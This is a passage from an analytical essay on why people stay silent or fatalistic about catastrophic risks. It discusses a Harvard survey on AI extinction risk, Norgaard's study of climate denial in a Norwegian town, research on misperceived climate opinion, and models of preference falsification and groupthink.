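A survey at Harvard in March 2026 came close to testing the message that Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to dismiss. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent.

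The estimate was of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. It may differ from the probability people assign to that outcome overall, since they might also expect governments to intervene.

The increase in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as the estimate. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the next, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

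People who knew less about the subject were more likely to change their minds. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
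| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern suggests that newcomers were learning something. They may also have been responding to social pressure after listening to a persuasive speaker among a sympathetic audience, although anonymous polling would have reduced that pressure. The experts' figure reflects only two people who lowered their estimates. The study had no comparison group, and the two researchers were the speaker and the moderator, so both had an interest in how the event turned out.

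The audience was also very different from the general public. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about human extinction, and people who avoid the subject would have stayed at home. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their initial median of 50 percent was ten times the figure that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although that survey's question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The matched answers cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Another 40 answered the first survey but not the second, and nobody knows whether they left early, or whether any who did left because they were upset, because they were unconvinced or for an unrelated reason.

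Still, the result counts against the idea that people automatically reject a message about extinction. It fits the experiments on frightening messages, in which the messages mostly persuaded the people who saw them. Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that this audience was unusually willing to think about death, as they do say of people who already worry about AI. That answer and the experimental results could both be right, because a message can persuade the people who come to hear it and still fail to attract anyone else.

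The surveys covered what people believed, but not what they meant to do. A listener might have gone home thinking that disaster was more likely than not, with no idea how she could help prevent it. Both the conflict model and Witte's model predict that she would then start to avoid the subject. A good test would have been to ask the audience six months later what they had read and done, but Kestin and Soares collected no names.

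## Norgaard's study of a Norwegian town that knew and did not act

The conflict model and Witte's model both describe a person facing a warning alone. But neighbours and colleagues who face the same threat can make it easier or harder to keep thinking about it. Kari Norgaard studied this influence in a rural town in western Norway during the warm winter of 2000–2001. Almost everyone she met there believed the climate was changing, and most seemed worried about it. Yet apart from remarking on the odd weather, they carried on as if they had never heard of climate change.

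### A winter without snow

Norgaard gives the town the pseudonym "Bygdaby". In *We Don't Really Want To Know* (2006), she reports that local temperatures were 4°C above the 30-year average in October, 5°C in November and 1.5°C in December. The snow came about two months late, in the second half of January. The ski resort had just spent 17 million kroner (about $1.8 million) on snow-making equipment, and its staff worked around the clock for 14 days to cover a single run 1,200 metres long. The run opened on 26 December with bare rock on either side. About three dozen employees started their winter jobs late, and hotels, shops and taxi drivers also lost business. A woman walking on the lake drowned when the ice broke under her.

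Ice fishing was also impossible. A resident told Norgaard that people used to come by train from eastern Norway to fish on the lake, but the ice had not been safe for nearly ten years.

The national press gave people chances to connect all this with climate change. Norgaard counted 34 stories on the subject in Norway's three largest newspapers between November and January, some of them on the front page. Each paper averaged about one story every eight days, which is regular but not heavy coverage. International climate talks failed at The Hague that autumn, and a major scientific report came out in January. Norgaard's accounts differ about the town's newspaper. According to the 2006 article, it did not discuss global warming, but according to her summary of her book, *Living in Denial* (2011), local as well as national papers explicitly blamed global warming for the warm winter.

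Norgaard reports that residents wrote no letters to the editor, put no pressure on politicians and did not cut down on fossil fuels.

### How Norgaard studied the town

Norgaard did her doctoral fieldwork between June 2000 and May 2001, in a community that she says had about 14,000 people. In his 2026 essay *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, the climate researcher Mike Hulme instead gives ten months and 12,000 people. Norgaard says in one interview that she arrived in Bygdaby in November, so she may have spent part of the year elsewhere in the region.

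Norgaard had personal reasons for choosing Norway. She told Hulme that she is a third-generation Norwegian-American who speaks the language and lived there as a teenager. The choice also ruled out several easy explanations for inaction. Americans who do nothing about climate change may doubt the science, lack the time or money, or take no interest in politics. Norwegians were rich and well educated, many were active in local politics, and they tied with the Japanese for the most newspapers read per head.

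Norgaard went to meetings, followed the local and national news, and noted which subjects people talked about and which they left out. She also interviewed 21 women and 25 men for one to two hours each, almost always in Norwegian. They included farmers, students, shopkeepers and supporters of six of the nine political parties active in the town. She chose people partly because they knew about local environmental politics, culture or history and could express their views well, so the sample was not random.

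In the interviews, Norgaard asked people what they saw as the most important challenges for the town, the country and the world. They often did not mention global warming, even though it was in the news and the mountain was bare. She then asked about the weather, then whether they thought the climate was changing, whether they talked about it with friends, and what responsibility Norwegians had.

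### The feelings that people wanted to avoid

Norgaard's explanation begins with the unpleasant feelings people had when they did think about climate change. She outlines them in *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change* (2009), a paper for the World Bank. Bjorn, a father in his thirties, wondered whether anyone would be able to live on earth in a hundred years. Others felt helpless because a solution would need many governments to cooperate, and they had so far failed to agree. Liv, a woman in her late sixties, said, "We must take it as it comes."

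Some people felt guilty. Eirik, who worked for the county, often had a bad conscience about driving and flying because he knew they made the problem worse. But he wanted his wife and children to have the holidays and other pleasures their friends had, and he expected trouble at home if he cut back.

Climate change also threatened people's picture of themselves. Norwegians liked to think of their nation as simple, fair and close to nature, and they were proud of its environmental record. It was awkward to be reminded that much of their prosperity came from selling oil.

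One way to cope was to think about something else. Norgaard quotes Vigdis, a student who was afraid when she sat down and thought about the melting ice but usually didn't think about it. Kjersti, a teacher, said, "We live in one way and we think in another." In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from her book, Norgaard calls this a "double reality". She adapted the term from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who wrote about the "double life" of people who carry on with their routines while knowing that a nuclear war could kill them at any moment.

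### How the town kept the subject at a distance

So far this resembles the investor who doesn't log in to see a loss she already knows about. But Norgaard claims that people in Bygdaby avoided the subject together, by following shared rules about what to notice, say and feel. She calls this socially organized denial.

She took much of this idea from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that people learn from their community what to ignore, and that what they ignore then seems naturally irrelevant. He calls this "optical socialization". Some of it is ordinary tact, as when dinner guests pretend not to hear their hosts quarrelling in the kitchen. Zerubavel also writes about conspiracies of silence, in which everyone in a group is aware of something but acts unaware of it, without anyone having to plan this. Norgaard goes further. She thinks the norms in Bygdaby kept climate change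 out of people's thoughts as well as their conversation.

The norms of attention directed people towards the past and the local area. Norgaard found that it was more normal in Bygdaby to talk about events from 200 years ago than to wonder what the town would be like in 20 years. Monuments, traditional dress and dialect encouraged this focus on the past, and residents joked that they had eyes in the backs of their heads. They also took more interest in the far north of Norway than in Denmark, which was much closer. Climate change fitted neither norm, because its worst effects lay in the future and mostly in other countries.

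Norms about feeling and conversation made climate change even harder to bring up. People were supposed to be tough, optimistic and in control, but climate change left them confused and afraid. Norgaard lists three ways they managed these feelings: limiting how much they heard about the subject, not thinking too far ahead, and concentrating on something they could do. The Society of Environmental Journalists' review of the book gives the example of recycling religiously.

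These rules worked a little differently from one setting to another.

- **In small talk**, people could mention climate change. Remarks about the strange weather often included a shake of the head and the word *klimaendring* (climate change), but the conversation went no further.
- **At meetings** of the political, volunteer and environmental groups that Norgaard attended, nobody raised it when they discussed strategy.
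- **At school**, people learned the facts. Eirik remembered lessons about greenhouse gases, and a high school student told Norgaard that "you have the knowledge, but you live in a completely different world."
- **At home**, parents found it difficult to discuss with their children.

A member of one of these groups who wanted to bring up climate change would have had to interrupt a discussion of practical local business, admit that she was frightened and had no solution, and perhaps make her neighbours feel guilty about their cars. If she kept quiet, she gave the others no reason to speak either. On Norgaard's account, each silence made the next feel more natural, until hardly anyone noticed that they were avoiding something.

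### Stories that restored innocence

Silence did not always keep the problem out of mind, because people kept encountering it in the news and the weather. People in Bygdaby already knew where their country's money came from, so they needed a different excuse from participants in the hidden-payoff game, who could keep an extra dollar with a clear conscience because they didn't know whether it hurt anyone. Norgaard found that the townspeople relied on a few familiar stories, some of which came from the government and most of which were at least partly true.

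| Story | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegians are simple people who live close to nature | Many valued rural life and the outdoors | Oil had made them some of the richest people in the world |
| America is much worse | The United States had 4 percent of the world's people and 25 percent of its emissions | The difference per person was much smaller |
| "Norway is a little land" | Its population is small | Its emissions per person were not |
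| "We have suffered" | Norway was fairly poor until quite recently | It was no longer poor |
| Norwegian oil and gas help the climate | Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, and Norwegian oil took fewer emissions to produce than other countries' oil | New gas plants would raise Norway's own emissions, which it had promised to limit |

Norgaard calls the last story a "claim to virtue", another of Lifton's terms, which he used for Nazi doctors who described killing patients as compassionate. The comparison seems badly chosen. The doctors' claim was monstrous, but whether Norwegian gas lowers global emissions is a question for energy economists. The answer depends on whether buyers use the gas instead of coal or in addition to it. The government had an obvious interest in one answer, which is a good reason to check its figures but doesn't make that answer false.

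With the other stories, as with Cohen's categories, we can't tell from the words alone whether a speaker is making an excuse. Norgaard classifies the stories by their effect, which is to make people feel better about their country. They would have that effect even on someone who believed them after looking carefully at the evidence.

### The part played by oil

Norway tripled its production of oil and gas in the ten years before Norgaard wrote her article. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, it had promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions from rising more than 1 percent above their 1990 level. By 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 20 percent, from 35.2 to 42.4 million tonnes. Anyone who wanted Norway to take climate change seriously would have had to question the industry that paid for much of the country's comfort.

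Norgaard argues that by not talking seriously about global warming, Bygdaby's residents helped make Norway's oil policy seem normal. She regards their silence as a matter of justice because they benefited from that policy, and she expected warming to hurt people in poorer countries long before it did much harm to Norwegians.

Norgaard identifies who gained from the silence but does not establish that the gain caused it. She writes that the public response was weak in every Western nation, and many of those nations have little or no oil. She later cited evidence that concern may be lower in richer countries with higher emissions. That would fit her view that people who benefit from fossil fuels prefer not to think about them. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that people in rich countries worry less because they expect to cope better with a warmer climate.

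### Why Norgaard rejected other explanations

When Norgaard began her research, most experts thought that people failed to act on climate change because they didn't understand it. She objected that a person needs to know only that carbon dioxide and similar gases are the main cause of warming, and that most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning coal and oil. A lack of information also could not explain why concern had fallen while the scientific evidence grew stronger. In Norwegian surveys, the share of people who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40 percent in 1989 to less than 10 percent in 2001.

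The 2009 paper adds an American study in which better-informed people were less concerned about global warming and felt less responsible for it. It also cites research suggesting that people stop paying attention when they realize there is no easy solution.

Her evidence that people in Bygdaby were well informed is weaker than it looks, because she chose interviewees partly for what they knew. Even so, Lars, a local political leader, was missing one of her two facts: he thought the climate was changing but could not tell whether pollution was responsible. In a 2001 survey of 15 countries, only 26 percent of people in Mexico, which did best, identified burning fossil fuels as the main cause. Norway may well have done better, but interviews with 46 hand-picked people can't establish what 14,000 knew. Still, Eirik knew both facts and did little about them, and more information would probably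 not have changed that.

Norgaard also considered whether people thought that everything was in good hands. She rejected this because Norwegians were becoming more sceptical that businesses would clean up after themselves, and only 14 percent expected the environment to improve. But 43 percent expected no major change and only 31 percent expected it to get worse, so complacency is more plausible than she allows.

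### What else the silence could mean

The residents might reasonably have judged that they could do nothing useful. One of them, Lene, told Norgaard, "There isn't anything to be done about it." Norgaard treats this as an expression of helplessness, but it is also a factual claim, and on a local scale it was roughly true, because a small town could not bring back its snow by driving less.

This explains the driving better than the lack of letters to the editor. A letter takes an hour, and Norway's government controlled the country's oil policy. But each letter would have made very little difference, so a resident might sensibly have left it to others, which economists call free riding. The sociologist James Jasper, in an endorsement of Norgaard's book, calls free riding "hardly a sufficient answer" to why people don't mobilize. He is probably right that it doesn't explain the guilt and fear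 that people described. But residents could have felt both and still have stayed quiet mainly because they thought speaking would achieve nothing.

They may also have had other priorities. Hulme quotes another reviewer, Ruth Greenspan Bell, who read the book as showing that people's present needs and desires outweigh vaguer worries about the future. Someone who makes that choice knowingly isn't denying anything. Eirik told a researcher about his guilt in some detail, so he seems closer to Anna, the householder who agrees that she ought to buy a pump but keeps putting it off, than to someone who refuses to see a problem.

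Another possibility is that the norms had nothing to do with fear. People who look to their town's past will ignore most things that are distant or in the future, including dull ones. Norgaard noticed that people treated global poverty and human rights much like climate change, and took this as a sign that all these subjects made them uncomfortable. But they also paid little attention to Denmark, which presumably didn't make anyone feel guilty. To show that people were avoiding painful feelings, a researcher would need to compare climate change with a subject that was just as remote but not upsetting.

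People in Bygdaby often mentioned climate change, and Norgaard was impressed by how much detail they knew about past weather. The silence she described was a lack of serious or political discussion. Many towns would probably seem silent by that standard on almost any national issue, and she does not compare discussion of climate change with discussion of, say, pensions.

Norgaard admits that she cannot prove that denial caused the inaction. She writes that people rarely notice when they shut something out, so they can't report it. She claims only that inaction was "at least partially" a matter of denial, in the words of the article's abstract. This claim is sensible but hard to test. If being upset shows that a resident has feelings to avoid, and being calm shows that the resident has avoided them, almost nothing a resident could say would count against the claim.

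The best evidence for avoidance is what people said about their own minds, and there is less of this than the number of quotations suggests. Vigdis described her own fear. But the man who held his hands in front of his eyes said that "people want to protect themselves a bit", which is a theory about other people. So is the remark that lots of people think they can't do anything about the problem. (In the article, that remark comes from Marit, a mother in her late thirties. In the book excerpt it comes from Ingrid, which is also the excerpt's name for the high school student. The names are all invented, so this may be a slip, but it illustrates how hard it is for anyone else to check the material.)

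The interviews may have produced some of the guilt as well. An American environmental sociologist was asking people what responsibility Norwegians had for climate change, and many would have felt they ought to sound troubled. Norgaard told Hulme that being an outsider helped her because she could ask basic questions about local life that a neighbour could not. Being an outsider may also have kept her out of some private conversations. She was the only observer and had no second town or ordinary winter for comparison.

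Still, Norgaard watched people over many months in ordinary settings, which surveys and laboratory games cannot do, and her description of a town where everyone knew about climate change and hardly anyone discussed it seriously is convincing. Her explanation of why is less secure. Harding writes in a 2015 review, also titled *Living in Denial*, that residents had no interest in deceiving others but many motives for deceiving themselves. Norgaard gives good evidence of these motives but much less evidence that people acted on them.

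### Later research and Norgaard's later views

Tessa van der Staak, a Norwegian anthropology student, set out to check whether Norgaard's findings still held. For *Understanding climate change in Oslo* (2019), she interviewed and observed people aged 18 to 35, finishing her fieldwork in February 2019. She suspected that attitudes might be changing, since school strikes for the climate spread to 125 countries soon afterwards. She discusses two main ideas about solutions, small everyday actions and faith in technology. Both could be new versions of the stories Norgaard heard, because they let people hope without confronting the oil industry, but they could also be sincere attempts to help. Young people in the capital are very different from the residents of a rural town, so a difference between the two studies would not show that Norway had changed.

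Katy Wright and Sarah Irwin, sociologists at the University of Leeds, challenge Norgaard's explanation more directly in a British study that combined a survey with interviews. In the British Sociological Association's *(Why) do people self-silence?*, they argue that norms of inattention don't fully explain why people don't talk about climate change, because a person who is happy to discuss it with one friend may say nothing to another. One woman's friends found the subject boring, and she decided not to go on about it to one of them because she would "rather keep her as a friend". Another participant stopped mentioning it in front of her son because she didn't want to upset him.

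These people were thinking about climate change and chose to stay quiet for someone else's sake, not to avoid their own feelings. An observer at the dinner table would have seen the same silence that Norgaard saw, but with a different cause. Some of them talked to friends only about shampoo bars and greener toilet paper. Many were politically active elsewhere and saw such small talk as a way to get others interested, though it could look like a way of avoiding politics.

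Wright and Irwin also warn against exaggerating the silence. In their survey, most of the very concerned people talked about climate change quite or very often, while most of the fairly concerned did so only every now and again. This suggests that how much people talk depends at least partly on how much they care. Fewer than 10 percent of Norwegians were very worried at the time, so if Bygdaby was typical, its silence may reflect mild concern more than suppressed fear. But silence could also reduce concern, because people who never hear a subject discussed may come to worry about it less.

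Norgaard later kept her main idea but gave more weight to whether people think action can succeed. In *Implicatory denial* (2017), written after follow-up work in the United States, she still says that emotion and social norms, not lack of information, keep people from acting. But she also describes people who ask why they should act when nobody else does, and who believe that political action can't succeed. This brings her closer to the alternative explanation that residents saw no point in acting.

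Norgaard recommends making it socially acceptable to talk about climate change and the feelings it causes, and starting with local projects that make the problem visible. Wright and Irwin are more doubtful about asking individuals to start these conversations, because doing so can put friendships and family peace at risk. They prefer a wider national discussion and changes that make it easier to live with lower emissions, so that people are less likely to take a remark about the climate as criticism of how they live. Norgaard's fieldwork can't settle whether more talk would have led to more action, because she studied one town with little of either.

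## How silence spreads through a group

The residents of Bygdaby, the town Norgaard studied, kept quiet about climate change without ever agreeing to. They might have wrongly thought their neighbours didn't share their worry. They might have known their neighbours were worried too, but not wanted to speak first. Or the truth might have been harder to bear because everyone else was ignoring it. Each possibility has its own theory, and the theories differ about what would get people talking.

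| Theory | Why people keep quiet | What should end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | They underestimate how many others agree with them | Accurate information about what others think |
| Preference falsification | They expect to suffer for speaking unless enough others speak too | A few people willing to go first, or a statement that everyone hears together |
| Contagious denial | Other people's denial makes the truth more painful | Making people less exposed to each other's mistakes |

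### Misjudging what others think

*Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) gives an example of pluralistic ignorance from the 1970s, when most white Americans supported racial desegregation but believed most others wanted segregation.

In her theory of the spiral of silence, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such a mistake can sustain itself. As Geiger and Swim summarize it, people look for signs of what others think and speak less freely if they think they are in the minority, especially on morally charged subjects. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so others who hold it keep quiet too.

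Geiger and Swim tested part of this on 305 students at Pennsylvania State University, none of whom doubted climate change. The students first picked the graph they thought best showed other students' opinions. Six weeks later, they imagined working on a project with four classmates when the conversation turned to the weather, and rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who thought most students were concerned leaned slightly against discussing it, averaging −0.23, while those who thought most students doubted climate change averaged −0.85.

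Students who thought most others were disengaged, or that opinion was polarized, were not clearly less willing to talk than those who thought most were concerned. Geiger and Swim count every answer other than "concerned" as a mistake, but this is questionable for "disengaged". In their screening survey, 38 percent of students called themselves concerned or very concerned, while 53 percent chose "cautious" or "disengaged". Only the belief that most students were doubters was plainly wrong, since just 9 percent were.

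Students who thought that others doubted climate change were reluctant to raise it because they expected to look less competent, though not less likeable. Their beliefs about the American public made no difference to their willingness to talk, perhaps because they would not be talking to the public.

In a second study, 194 students answered a question about climate change with electronic clickers and then saw a fake graph of their class's results. The graph showed, at random, either that most of the class was concerned or that most was not. Students were more willing to join a discussion when the class seemed to agree with them, and this held for doubters as well as for concerned students. Correcting a false impression of what the group thinks could therefore encourage the majority to speak while silencing the minority.

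The study had no control group that saw no graph, so it can't show whether the agreeable result encouraged students to speak or the disagreeable one discouraged them. Everyone in a session also saw the same graph, and there were fewer than 20 sessions, so differences between classes may explain some of the result. Telling students that concern was rising or falling had no effect on their willingness to speak, contrary to a prediction of the spiral of silence.

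### How large the misperception is

For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 Americans to estimate how many other Americans worried about climate change or supported certain policies. They compared these estimates with polls that used the same policy descriptions.

| | Actual share | Average estimate |
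|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79 and 88 percent of people guessed too low on each question. Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 percentage points lower than Democrats', but average estimates were below half in both parties. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state.

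Some of this error may have little to do with climate change. People tend to underestimate large shares of anything and overestimate small ones, and someone with no idea will often guess 50 percent. But such guesses should pull the average towards 50, not below it. Sparkman and colleagues found signs of other causes, since estimates were less accurate among people who watched conservative news or lived in more conservative places, even after allowing for their own politics.

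The gap is not peculiar to America. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, they thought that 43 percent of their compatriots would. The average estimate was too low in every country. In 55 of these countries, which Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, analysed again, the gap ranged from 11 percentage points in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina. (This is Sandra Geiger, not the Nathaniel Geiger of the classroom studies.)

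It is less clear that these people were wrong about their neighbours. Saying yes to a pollster is free, and a person who guesses 43 percent may be predicting how many would actually pay. In an American test, people who said yes gave 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said no. The answers therefore predict giving to some extent, but this doesn't show that 69 percent of people worldwide would pay every month.

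### Whether correcting the misperception changes behaviour

If people keep quiet because they misjudge what others believe, correcting them should make them more willing to speak. Geiger and colleagues tested this with 3,653 people in 11 countries. They reminded everyone of their own estimate of how many people in their country believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. They also showed half of the participants the real figure from a recent poll, which ranged from 71 percent in Indonesia to 88 percent in Brazil.

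Learning the real figure made almost no difference to people who accepted human-caused climate change. Their willingness to give their opinion to strangers rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The plausible range was −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers found strong evidence that the message did not change people's willingness to alter their lifestyle, their support for government action or their belief that their compatriots could prevent the damage together.

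People seem to have believed the figure. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who saw it gave estimates about 11 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Yet it seems not to have made people much more willing to act, perhaps because learning that others believe in climate change has too little bearing on whether they decide to do something about it.

The experiment measured only what people said they would do. Geiger and colleagues also cite a test in 63 countries in which a message about public agreement on climate change again changed no outcome other than the perception it targeted. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports outcomes that include sharing information on social media and doing a task to get trees planted, so the 63-country test came closer to measuring behaviour. Its results do not support the hope that better information about public opinion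 will produce action.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, Sandra Geiger says that people must speak up to break the spiral of silence. She and her colleagues argue that even a tiny effect could matter, because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next person to do so. That is possible, but nobody in their experiment had a chance to start such a chain.

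### Why a public statement can matter when everyone already knows

People can also keep quiet when they have a fairly good idea of what others think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's views under social pressure. An engineer may think a plan is dangerous but praise it because the director likes it, and suspect that her colleagues are doing the same. Whether she objects depends on how many of them she thinks would back her.

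Suppose ten engineers all privately think a dam is unsafe. The first will object even if nobody else has, the second once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. Once the first engineer objects, the other nine follow. But if the second engineer were slightly more cautious and waited for two others to object, the first would object alone and the dam would go ahead, even though all ten would still privately think it unsafe.

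So the theory predicts that a long silence can end abruptly after a small event, and Kuran used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. It explains such changes afterwards much better than it predicts them, because nobody can observe how many others must speak out before each person will.

The political scientist Michael Chwe has studied the related problem of how people come to know what others know. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public statement can make a fact common knowledge even if everyone already knew it.

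Maria and Tom are two of the engineers, and the numbers here are again invented. If both object to the dam, each gains 10. If only one objects, that person loses 30. Anyone who stays silent neither gains nor loses. Objecting is therefore worthwhile for Maria only if she thinks Tom is more than 75 percent likely to object too. Both have read a report showing that the dam is unsafe, but each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other has read it, so neither objects.

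A secretary now tells Maria in confidence that Tom has read the report, and tells Tom the same about Maria. Each knows that the other has read it, but Maria doesn't know that the secretary spoke to Tom. She assumes he still puts the chance that she has read it at 60 percent and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. Tom reasons the same way about her. If the secretary reads the report aloud to both of them, these doubts disappear and they can safely object together. They may still not object, because each could fear that the other will lose their nerve.

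This offers another explanation for the weak results in the 11 countries. Each participant read the poll figure alone, and so learned what others believed but not whether those others had seen the figure too. In the classroom study, everyone looked at the same graph in the same room, and the effect was easier to detect. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason, but researchers could test the explanation by giving people the same accurate figure either privately or in front of each other. The theory also gives people a reason to write open letters, as staff at AI laboratories have done, even when their colleagues have already heard every argument in them.

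### When other people's denial makes the truth harder to face

Neither Kuran's theory nor Chwe's requires self-deception. Maria knows that the dam is unsafe. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) explains how members of a group could deceive themselves about what they know. Irving Janis, one of the two psychologists behind the conflict model, popularized the word "groupthink" in 1972 in his work on policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

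Bénabou's model has five steps.

1. Everyone in a group sees the same news about a joint project, which may be good or bad.
2. Each person accepts the news or, if it is bad, may dismiss it.
3. Each decides whether to keep working on the project, which takes effort.
4. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread about it.
5. The outcome arrives, and it depends partly on each person's own work and partly on everyone else's.

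Everyone in the model sees the same news, so nobody can learn anything by copying the others. This differs from ordinary herding, in which people follow a crowd because the crowd may know something they don't.

A person's final payoff is θ[αe + (1 − α)ē], where e is 1 if she works on the project and 0 if she doesn't, ē is the average of e among the others, and α is the weight given to her own work. The project's value, θ, is positive after good news. If it is negative after bad news, everyone who keeps working harms the others.

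In a hypothetical example, the project is worth 10 to a group member after good news and −10 after bad. Half of that value depends on her own work, and the effort of working subtracts 2 from her payoff. She also feels hope or dread worth 0.6 times the gain or loss she expects. If she dismisses a warning, she forgets it completely, keeps working and expects a gain of 10, which gives her hope worth 6.

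| After a warning | If she accepts it | If she dismisses it | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others accept it | 0 | −2 − 5 + 6 = −1 | Accept |
| The others dismiss it, which harms her | −5 − 3 = −8 | −2 − 10 + 6 = −6 | Dismiss |
| The others dismiss it, which doesn't harm her | 0 | −2 − 5 + 6 = −1 | Accept |

If the others accept the warning, everyone stops work and she has nothing to dread. Denial would give her some hope, but she would lose more by mistakenly working than she would gain from the hope. If the others dismiss the warning, she loses 5 because of them whatever she does. Accepting the truth then means expecting that loss, and dreading it takes another 3 from her. Denial spares her the dread, so she joins them. In the last row, the others' mistakes don't affect her, so she has no more reason to deny the truth than when they accept the warning.

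Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. In the illustration, a group of realists stays realistic and a group of deniers stays in denial, although both groups have the same preferences and saw the same warning. Each realist ends up with 0 and each denier with −6.

People may know that they tend to forget bad news, and trust their own optimism less as a result. If good news was 90 percent likely at the outset, this lowers the −6 to −7.2, which is still better than −8. Bénabou shows that both kinds of group are possible, for some weight on hope and dread, when

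(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the initial probability of good news and θ_H and θ_L are the values of the project after good and bad news. The right side is the loss that other people's denial inflicts on her. In the illustration it is 5, against 2 on the left. If their denial did her no harm, the right side would be zero and the condition could not hold.

Other people's optimism is sometimes useful even after bad news, as on a losing sports team. Their optimism makes the situation less bad, so each person finds the news easier to accept. Denial by some people therefore makes others less likely to deny the news. Bénabou thinks this distinguishes good morale from groupthink.

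Very bad news can end denial. If the project were worth −30 after a warning, denial among deniers would bring her −26 and acceptance −24, so she would accept the warning. The investors who looked at their accounts during the worst of 2008 behaved similarly. But Bénabou shows that worse news can also encourage denial when people's fates are closely tied, because it increases the damage that the others will do.

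The model predicts that denial in organizations will spread from the top down, because managers affect their workers' prospects more than the reverse. It also predicts that people will want to protect dissenters in advance, for example through whistle-blower laws, because they may all prefer to ignore the messenger once bad news comes. In a variant where people choose whether to learn the news, avoidance spreads if one person's ignorance increases the risks to others.

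### How well the evidence fits the model

Bénabou writes that no formal study of such denial existed at the level of a firm or market, and he relies mainly on case studies. Employees at the energy company Enron held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have moved that money elsewhere at almost any time before the company collapsed, but most never did. Bénabou also cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale to investors were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the market.

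Insiders in these cases lost their own money too, which counts against the idea that they knew the truth and were merely cheating their customers. But the cases don't show that denial spread from one person to another. Optimists about house prices may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgages, and Enron's employees may have believed what the company told them.

Bénabou lists global warming among the problems to which the model might apply, because a single person has little power over it but is heavily affected by what everyone else does. AI catastrophe would fit the same description. In the model, a woman who sees that governments and companies are ignoring a danger has more reason to stop thinking about it herself. She might instead become angry and try to persuade them, but the basic model leaves this out because its members can choose only what to believe and whether to work, not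 whether to argue with each other. According to the abstract of the 2009 version of the paper, the model can account for fatalism and collective resignation as well as false optimism.

### What people think others believe about AI risk

To test for pluralistic ignorance about AI catastrophe, researchers need to ask people both what they believe and what they think others believe. Pollsters regularly ask the first question, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes American concern about AI as bipartisan. A brief web search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that included the second question.

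The climate results are a poor guide to what such a survey would find. Americans' misperceptions about climate policy are related to partisan news and local politics, which may matter less for AI because the parties are closer together on it. People who follow the AI debate closely could even overestimate how worried other people are, if they assume that everyone shares their friends' concern.

A useful survey would ask people what they think their colleagues and friends believe, as well as what they think the general public believes. The students in Geiger and Swim's study were less willing to speak when they thought other students disagreed with them, regardless of what they thought the country as a whole believed. An AI engineer deciding whether to mention her fears at lunch probably cares more about what the people at her table think than about national opinion.

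## Fatalism: accepting the threat and giving up

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. An AI engineer who mentions her fears at lunch, for example, might find that her colleagues share them and are willing to talk about them, but see no point in doing anything.

### Four positions that sound alike

People often confuse fatalism with a high estimate of the risk, despair, or doomism, the public stance that catastrophe is nearly certain and effort is pointless. Any of these could describe a homeowner by a river.

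| Position | What it is | What the homeowner might say |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate of risk | A belief about how likely the disaster is | "The river will almost certainly flood this winter" |
| Despair | A feeling | "I lie awake and can't see any future here" |
| Fatalism | A belief about one's influence | "The damage will be the same whatever I do" |
| Doomism | A public stance | "Sandbags are a waste of time, and the council should admit it" |

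Someone can be sure that a flood is coming and still fill sandbags, so accepting a threat doesn't make a person fatalistic. Fatalism doesn't require pessimism either. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study in which some people agreed that they needn't worry about global warming "because nature will take care of it". They expected a good outcome and thought that human effort had nothing to do with it.

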